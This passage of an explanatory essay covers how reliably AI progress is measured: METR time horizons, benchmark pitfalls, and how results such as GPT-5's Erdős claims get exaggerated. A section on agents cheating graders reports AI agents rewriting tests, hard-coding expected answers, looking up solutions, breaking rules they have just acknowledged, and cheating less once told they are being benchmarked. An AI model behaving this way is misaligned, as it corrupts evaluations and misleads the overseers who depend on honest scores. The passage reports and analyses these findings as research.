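The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. By Cotra's count, METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls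 to 50%.

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much the figure depended on other choices. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Using other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

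In one of METR's checks, the analyst edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

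In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR's November tasks extend the range, but they rely on estimates of how long people would take. When METR compared earlier estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four.

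Cotra sees a deeper problem with very long tasks, because a team can divide up a month-long project in a way that two people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failed test. She compares some big projects to a school exam with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of thirty seconds each. If many long projects are like that, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer ones by splitting them up, and the horizon would stop being a very useful measure. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

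### What errors do to the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the percentage error varied with task length. Suppose measured horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If METR had overestimated only the long tasks, and the final horizon were really four hours, the doubling time would be six months.

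ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November 2026, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the doubling time could change.

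Even a well-established past trend doesn't determine future progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data available before the November update. The curves fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Why no scale has equal steps

In August 2026 Lewis argued that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability. Temperature does, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 21. Without such a scale, nobody can establish that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Better data wouldn't remove this objection. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that he is 50% better.

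The Epoch index converts scores into equal units of capability, but that equality comes from the choice of σ, the S-shaped curve that relates capability to score. Under this curve, moving from 27% to 50% takes as much added capability as moving from 50% to 73%. The data don't establish this assumption, and when Epoch tried a version with straight lines in place of the curve, it fitted the data about as well.

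Designers aim new benchmarks at whatever current models are starting to do, and Lewis thinks this may explain why the index began rising faster in 2024. Around then, developers released models trained to reason step by step, and researchers released many new tests of mathematics, code and reasoning. If the new tests separate those models more sharply than the old tests did, the index could rise faster even if capability didn't. METR's horizon also began growing faster in 2024, but Lewis suspects a similar cause, because models were then moving from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. He calls his evidence about the index far from conclusive.

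Hours look like a better unit because two hours is twice one hour, but Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows much faster than its difficulty. A student may take weeks to solve a problem that an expert solves in an hour, yet the student need not be hundreds of times worse at mathematics. Each gain of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes doubles its horizon, so equal gains in that share produce exponential growth in the horizon.

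He then considers what would follow if capability were proportional to hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the upgrade was much smaller than the progress before it. It took about 12.5 doublings to get from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of perhaps three seconds, to Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 added only 1.3.

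Lewis is right that neither picture shows the true size of the advance. His argument counts against critics of AI as much as enthusiasts. A benchmark score that flattens near 100% is no evidence that capability has flattened, and a straight line on Epoch's index doesn't show that capability is growing steadily. The argument doesn't undermine METR's central finding, that the length of software task models can complete has been doubling, provided people read it as a finding about tasks. That finding is useful whether or not a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

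### Order and rate

The order of systems is much more reliable than the measured distances between them. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score on a relevant test is probably better at the underlying skill. Changing the formula usually doesn't change the order of the models, and Epoch's index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of them.

The METR author sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about seventeen times GPT-5's two hours. Even if GPT-5's figure were 2.3 times too low and GPT-6 Astra's 2.3 times too high, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would still be more than three times as long. Rankings can also differ from one skill to another, so a ranking in software may not hold for other skills.

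Exact rates are not reliable measures of capability. "Doubling every 3.6 months" describes one set of tasks under one method, and METR's figure has roughly halved since 2025 as METR added newer models and longer tasks. For large questions, Lewis recommends concrete indicators where they exist. To judge whether AI threatens computer security, for example, people can look at attacks and insurance premiums.

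## How a published advance can turn out to be empty

Rankings of AI systems depend on scores, which can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. A researcher may compare a new method with a weak one, or accidentally let test answers into the training data. A company may test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Other researchers have exposed such faults by repeating the work under stricter conditions, which shows how much of each gain remains.

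### Search results that didn't add up

Researchers usually measure a new method's gain against an older method, the baseline. If the baseline is weak, the gain can be real without advancing the field. Suppose the best existing search engine scores 0.25, and a researcher adds an idea to a basic engine that raises its score from 0.18 to 0.21. The improved engine is still worse than the best one, and nobody knows whether the idea would help the best one. If later researchers also start from 0.18, they can report gains for years without passing 0.25.

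Some published advances in search engine research turned out to be empty, as Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues found in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009). For a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the same team tabulated results from 108 papers presented at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The papers used document collections from TREC, a series of competitions in which many teams run the same queries on the same documents.

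The usual score was mean average precision. For each relevant document in a query's results, it measures the share of results up to and including that document that are relevant, then averages those shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all queries.

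Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend over the decade. Very few beat the best automatic system from the original competitions, even though later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. A free search system called Terrier scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores did rise on one web search task.

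The computer scientist Jimmy Lin (2018) complained that papers on neural networks for search were repeating the mistake. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) supported this with a survey of results on one standard collection, where no neural method beat a strong older baseline. But Lin recanted a year after his complaint, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). By then researchers had begun using BERT, a pretrained transformer from Google, and it had improved search substantially. The evidence of stagnation had been sound, but it was out of date within about a year.

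Armstrong and colleagues wanted researchers to report the best earlier results, test their ideas on several search systems and enter their scores in a public database. They admitted that these practices would be hard to adopt, because few new methods could compete with the established systems and reviewers might reject the papers.

### Recommending whatever is popular

Recommender systems suggest products, articles or films to each user. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommenders presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven, even after requesting any missing code and data and waiting 30 days for a reply. Simple methods often beat six of those seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned non-neural method.

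One of the six was the collaborative memory network, which its designers had reported as better than every baseline they tried. The usual test hides one item that each user chose and checks whether the system puts it among its first five suggestions. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran this test on data from three websites:

| Method | CiteULike | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same popular items for everyone | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |
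| Simple graph method | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Collaborative memory network | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |

The graph method goes from a user to an item they chose, then to another user who chose it, and then to a different item that the second user chose. It beat the neural network on two of the three sites. On the third, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked best, which was not tested in the original paper.

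Uneven tuning explains much of this. Every method has settings, such as how many similar users to consult, and researchers naturally put more effort into tuning their own. The network's designers reported its best settings but did not explain how they had tuned its rivals. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. They also found that researchers often compare a new neural network only with other neural networks, so a network that beat only weak baselines becomes a weak baseline for the next one.

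A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The 2020 report in *Science* that progress had stalled in search and product recommendation drew on studies like this one. The problem persists. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that none of the papers it examined on a newer family of recommenders shared the code for their baselines, though reproducibility in the field had improved over the decade. Such studies are good evidence that some new methods add nothing to old ones, but only in the fields where someone has checked.

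### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use, usually information about the test answers. Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 200 patients and sets aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. For any test scan, there is about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of the same patient's other four scans is in the training data. A model can then score well by recognizing patients it has already seen, and fail on new ones. The hospital can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set.

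Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, studied research that draws scientific conclusions from how well a trained model predicts something. They collected reviews that had found leakage errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total. They then reran studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed to do far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that claimed this advantage had a leakage error. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

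The count of 329 doesn't measure how common leakage is, because it covers only fields where someone had looked for it. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that authors fill in a form with each paper, explaining how they kept training and test data apart and why each input would be available when the model makes a real prediction.

### Seeing the questions in advance

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This overlap, called contamination, can make a model that has memorized answers look as if it can reason. Developers try to remove text that matches known tests, but a reworded question can get past a filter that looks for matching phrases.

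The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. From an initial 2,108 problems, they discarded any for which a second person got a different answer. They had 1,205 left after further checks and after matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

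A drop in scores on the new test would mean little if its problems were harder than those in GSM8k, but three checks found no sign that they were. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

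Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them than on GSM8k, whereas the leading models did about as well on both. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, still solved over half of GSM1k, though its accuracy fell by 6%.

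The leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorized answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with altered versions of the GSM8k questions. The small model Gemma 2 2B made 6% more logical errors on the altered questions, while GPT-4o's gap was about 1%. Two other small models did slightly better on the altered questions, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

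Test makers can also keep their questions private, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, they must send the developer the questions. Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes. FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this kind of drawback to private tests.

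### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. Nobody can memorize the test because users keep bringing new requests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe another way to inflate a score. They analyzed two million of these votes, covering 243 models, and found that the organizers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

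A company can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose two versions both deserve a score of 1,200, but luck in the voting gives each an equal chance of scoring 1,190 or 1,210. In one of the four equally likely outcomes, both score 1,190, and in the other three, at least one scores 1,210. The higher score therefore averages (1,190 + 3 × 1,210)/4, or 1,205, which is 5 points more than either version deserves.

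Real errors vary more smoothly. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what Singh and colleagues' margins of error imply, the expected best score keeps rising:

| Equally good versions tested | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap wide enough to fit four models from other companies or laboratories. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are a less useful guide to the size of the effect, because they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. When versions differ in quality, part of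 the gain is real, because the company is picking a better model as well as one that scored well by chance.

Companies with more models on Arena also collect more of its users' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The team disclosed that most of its members worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their duplicate submission is still convincing, because anyone with access could repeat it.

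They recommended that the organizers publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. New votes on the chosen version alone would also remove the luck from its score.

### Tests that measure something else

An accurate score can still mislead if the test doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. A test that measures the intended ability has construct validity, an idea from psychology, where researchers can't directly observe traits such as personality. GSM8k, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses short word problems and a program that checks whether the final number matches the correct answer. A model could reason correctly and still lose the point by writing its answer in the wrong format.

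In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete tasks from real work.

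Many benchmark designers used questions that were easy to get, such as those from school and professional exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This matters because many reported gains are small. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 70% could easily score from 64% to 76%, so a new model that scores 73% may be no better.

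The review required judgment, and two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the review's percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers precisely define the ability they want to test, sample questions that represent all of it, and test separately for skills that might interfere, such as following a format. Researchers can also check that benchmarks for the same ability rank models similarly and that benchmarks for different abilities don't agree too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

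### Agents that cheat the grader

An agent sometimes gets a high score without doing the task. It may write code that only returns the answers the tests expect, change the tests, or search the internet for a published solution. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. It has become a bigger problem as models have gained tools, because a model that can only answer multiple-choice questions can't change the tests or look up solutions.

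In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that testers repeat each variant five times. It gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

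| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain its difference from Gemini 4 Neon, but not the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

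Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating inflates benchmark scores, which the rates above don't show. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), he gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, then audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% after he removed the passes that involved cheating. Counting such passes made one model's score five times as high.

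Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the added instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its own cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol would note that an action broke the rules and then take it anyway.

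Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of records from the same kind of test. NIST examined old records from various models and warned that its tool could miss cases. The British institute, AISI, also used a language model to look for cheating and treats its results as minimum estimates for the same reason.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. In a quick and admittedly tentative experiment on one task, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Low cheating rates on a recognizable test may therefore understate cheating in ordinary use. For capability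 scores, the best remedy is to read the records of successful runs and discard those in which the model broke the rules, as Kouremetis did.

### Could these faults explain the long-run rise?

Weak baselines can't explain the rise in language models' scores since 2019, because a model's score on a fixed test doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Selective submission can't explain most of the rise either, at least when the versions are equally good. In the example above, picking the best of 27 versions added 20 points, enough for a model to win about 53% of votes against an equally good one. That can change the order of close rivals, but it is far too little to make a weak model look strong.

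Contamination is a more plausible explanation, and new questions are the best test for it. GPT-2, from 2019, solved very few grade-school math problems in either GSM8k or the new set. By June 2024 the top reported scores on GSM8k were above 95%, and leading models did about equally well on the new problems. Even the largest drop Zhang and colleagues found, 8 points, would only lower a score of 95% to 87%.

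Zhang and colleagues modelled their work on a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and others, who had rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old test came with gains at least as large on the new one. The progress was therefore real, even though the old scores were too high.

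Cheating could distort recent scores more than contamination did, since it accounted for more than a third of the passes in Kouremetis's audit. If every generation of models cheated equally often, scores would be too high but would still rise. Cheating would exaggerate the rise only if newer models cheated more, but in Gray Swan's results, Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given Peralice's experiment, some of that decline may come from models recognizing tests.

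Contamination can't explain the new mathematical proofs of 2026 either. Developers may have tried many problems and announced only the successes. That would make the success rate look too high, but each proof would still be correct.

Poor construct validity is harder to rule out, because new questions of the same kind have the same weakness. GSM1k shows that models did get better at short word problems with whole-number answers, but that is a small part of what people mean by general ability. Improvement on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Models improved rapidly at software tasks, for example, without becoming good at METR's tasks that depend on judgment.

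## How results grow in the telling, and how to check one

Few people read the paper or code behind a new AI result. Most hear about it from an announcement, news story or social media post, so even sound research can mislead them if someone overstates it along the way. This happened with neural networks almost as soon as they existed.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, showed reporters in Washington the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy was funding. He simulated it on an IBM computer, which read cards with squares marked on either the left or the right. After 50 trials, the program began to tell left-marked cards from right-marked ones.

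The next day the *New York Times* printed an agency report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the report, Rosenblatt said the machine would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that perceptrons might explore other planets. The report also described the test with the cards, so a careful reader could see how little the machine had done.

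In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. But the *Times* article attributes its boldest predictions to the Navy and to Rosenblatt himself. If it reported them accurately, much of the exaggeration began with the people who built the machine.

Some of the predictions came true. The article said later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech instantly, and much larger neural networks now do both. The predictions were still hype in 1958, because learning to tell left from right on a card was no evidence for them.

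### Who gains at each step

A result usually passes from a researcher to a press officer, then to a reporter and an editor. Each of them typically knows less about the work than the person before and has less space to describe it. Qualifications take up space and make a result sound less interesting, so they are often the first thing to go. Suppose a program does well at finding tumors in a small study:

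| Step | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | On 500 old scans from one hospital, the program found as many lung tumors as three radiologists did | |
| Announcement | Program matches radiologists at finding lung tumors | The small test and the single hospital |
| News story | AI can read scans as well as doctors | The limit to one disease |
| Headline | Will AI replace your doctor? | The difference between one task and a whole job |

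Everyone in this chain gains something by overstating, though nobody has to lie. Researchers compete for grants and jobs. University press offices want coverage, and the University of Reading called it a milestone when Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges. Companies want customers and investors, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* notes that AI companies can choose to report only their best results. Reporters must convince their editors that a story matters, and editors need people to click on it.

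The best measurements of this process come from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

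| Kind of exaggeration | Relevant press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The study doesn't prove that the releases were the cause, because a press officer and a reporter could each exaggerate an exciting topic independently. But reporters often work directly from press releases, and the differences are large. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so universities may gain less from exaggerating than their press officers expect. The study used the paper as the baseline, so it misses any exaggeration in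 the paper itself.

AI companies have a strong influence on what the press reports about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. The study shows that reporters often relied on sources with a commercial interest in AI, though it did not measure the articles' accuracy.

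The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed AI researchers for a 2025 panel report. In the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Rodney Brooks writes that 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Ninety percent said the mismatch was hindering research, and most of them thought hype was driving the direction of research.

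These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Only 36% of the survey's respondents chose to answer these questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so. Respondents were asked "in what way" the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. The 79% also doesn't show that people overestimate AI, because a researcher who thought the public underestimated it would have given the same answer. Brooks interprets the result as a complaint about overblown claims, which is plausible but goes beyond what respondents were asked.

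His chapter also borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, submarines and rockets, people would constantly mistake claims about one for claims about all of them. "AI" covers a similarly varied range of programs, so a report that "AI" can do something may be true of only one system, which most readers will never use.

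### Six questions to ask about a claim

A non-expert can still check a lot, because most of these questions are about documents and people rather than technical details.

1. What is the primary document? This is the paper, proof, code or data in which the researchers present their result. Its wording is often more modest than the headline. If there isn't one, the claim rests on somebody's word.
2. What was new? The system may have done something for the first time, found an answer that somebody had already published, or beaten a weak rival.
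3. What did people contribute? They may have chosen the problem, suggested the method, thrown out wrong answers or written most of the proof around one step that came from the model.
4. How did the researchers choose the example? A success that they picked from a thousand attempts is less impressive than one from three, unless the success is valuable in itself.
5. Can outsiders examine the result? They need access to whatever the claim is about, such as the finished proof or the program.
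6. Who has checked it, and what did they check? The best checkers have nothing to gain from the result. Their check also has to cover the claim in the headline, which may be broader than the part they examined.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026 shows why the fourth and fifth questions matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company presented results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, or about 9%. An earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, so a success rate means little without details of the problems and the computing power used. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Outsiders could read all the proofs, but only ten came with the prompts that produced them, so it is hard to judge what people contributed to the rest.

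### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash prizes for solving them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, where he marks each one as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site in October 2025. He and a colleague, Mark Sellke, used GPT-5 to look for solutions to the open problems.

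Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president in charge of science, went further and posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

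Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and he had marked them as open only because he didn't know about those papers. Weil deleted his post.

Asking what was new would have exposed the mistake, because the primary documents were papers that other people had written, some of them decades before GPT-5 found them. Even without seeing the papers, a reader could have asked what "open" meant on Bloom's site. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems went from open to solved there between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them because people had rediscovered an old proof. The exaggeration came entirely from replacing "listed as open", which was accurate, with "previously unsolved", which was false.

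GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the person who maintains the list had missed. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported such finds separately from new solutions. After running its Gemini model on 700 problems, it listed four new solutions and forgotten solutions to nine others.

The same mistake can happen without a company or a press office. On Christmas morning in 2025, an undergraduate named Kevin Barreto announced on Bloom's site that he and a friend, Liam Price, had used a language model to solve problem 333. They believed this was the first time a model had, on its own, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had made it once before, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more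 carefully.

### When the correction goes too far

People can also overstate a correction. About four days after Weil's post, the columnist Parmy Olson treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil had presented the solutions as new. The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's announcements needed checking, but hardly any evidence about whether the model could solve open problems, because finding a published answer neither requires that ability nor rules it out.

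MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (December 15, 2025) called 2025 "a year of reckoning". It said that the heads of the top AI companies had made promises they couldn't keep, including one about scientific discoveries. That was a fair complaint about the October claim, but the promise about discoveries began to look much better soon after the article was published.

On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. That May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted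 in Quanta Magazine, said he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to a top mathematics journal.

Speech recognition went through a longer version of the same cycle. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026), a speech researcher, recalls that Bill Gates repeatedly predicted when it would become mainstream, giving dates from 2002 to 2015. Pieraccini admits that he made similar promises in the 1990s, and writes that meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". Skeptics were right to distrust the dates, but wrong if they concluded that the technology would never arrive.

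Some more careful skeptics accept the new results but argue that they are of a limited kind. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security, sorted AI's mathematical advances into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. The second group is so broad that it would include much of human mathematics. The first is easier to test, and by Leech and colleagues' count, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results in October (21%) were counterexamples.

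### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that *a* is exactly 1/2 at every other zero.

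These zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. It also limits the error for every larger number.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This announcement was unusual because there was no paper. Alpöge instead published a four-page note with the proof itself, about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Anyone could download the code.

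Unlike GPT-5's ten solutions, this result could not have come from a forgotten paper, because mathematicians had been watching the problem for more than 160 years. Both Alpöge and Claude contributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A headline saying that AI alone had proved the hypothesis would therefore exaggerate, though less than Weil did.

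The choice of example matters less here than usual, because a valid proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude at the same problem in August.

### What it means to check a proof in Lean

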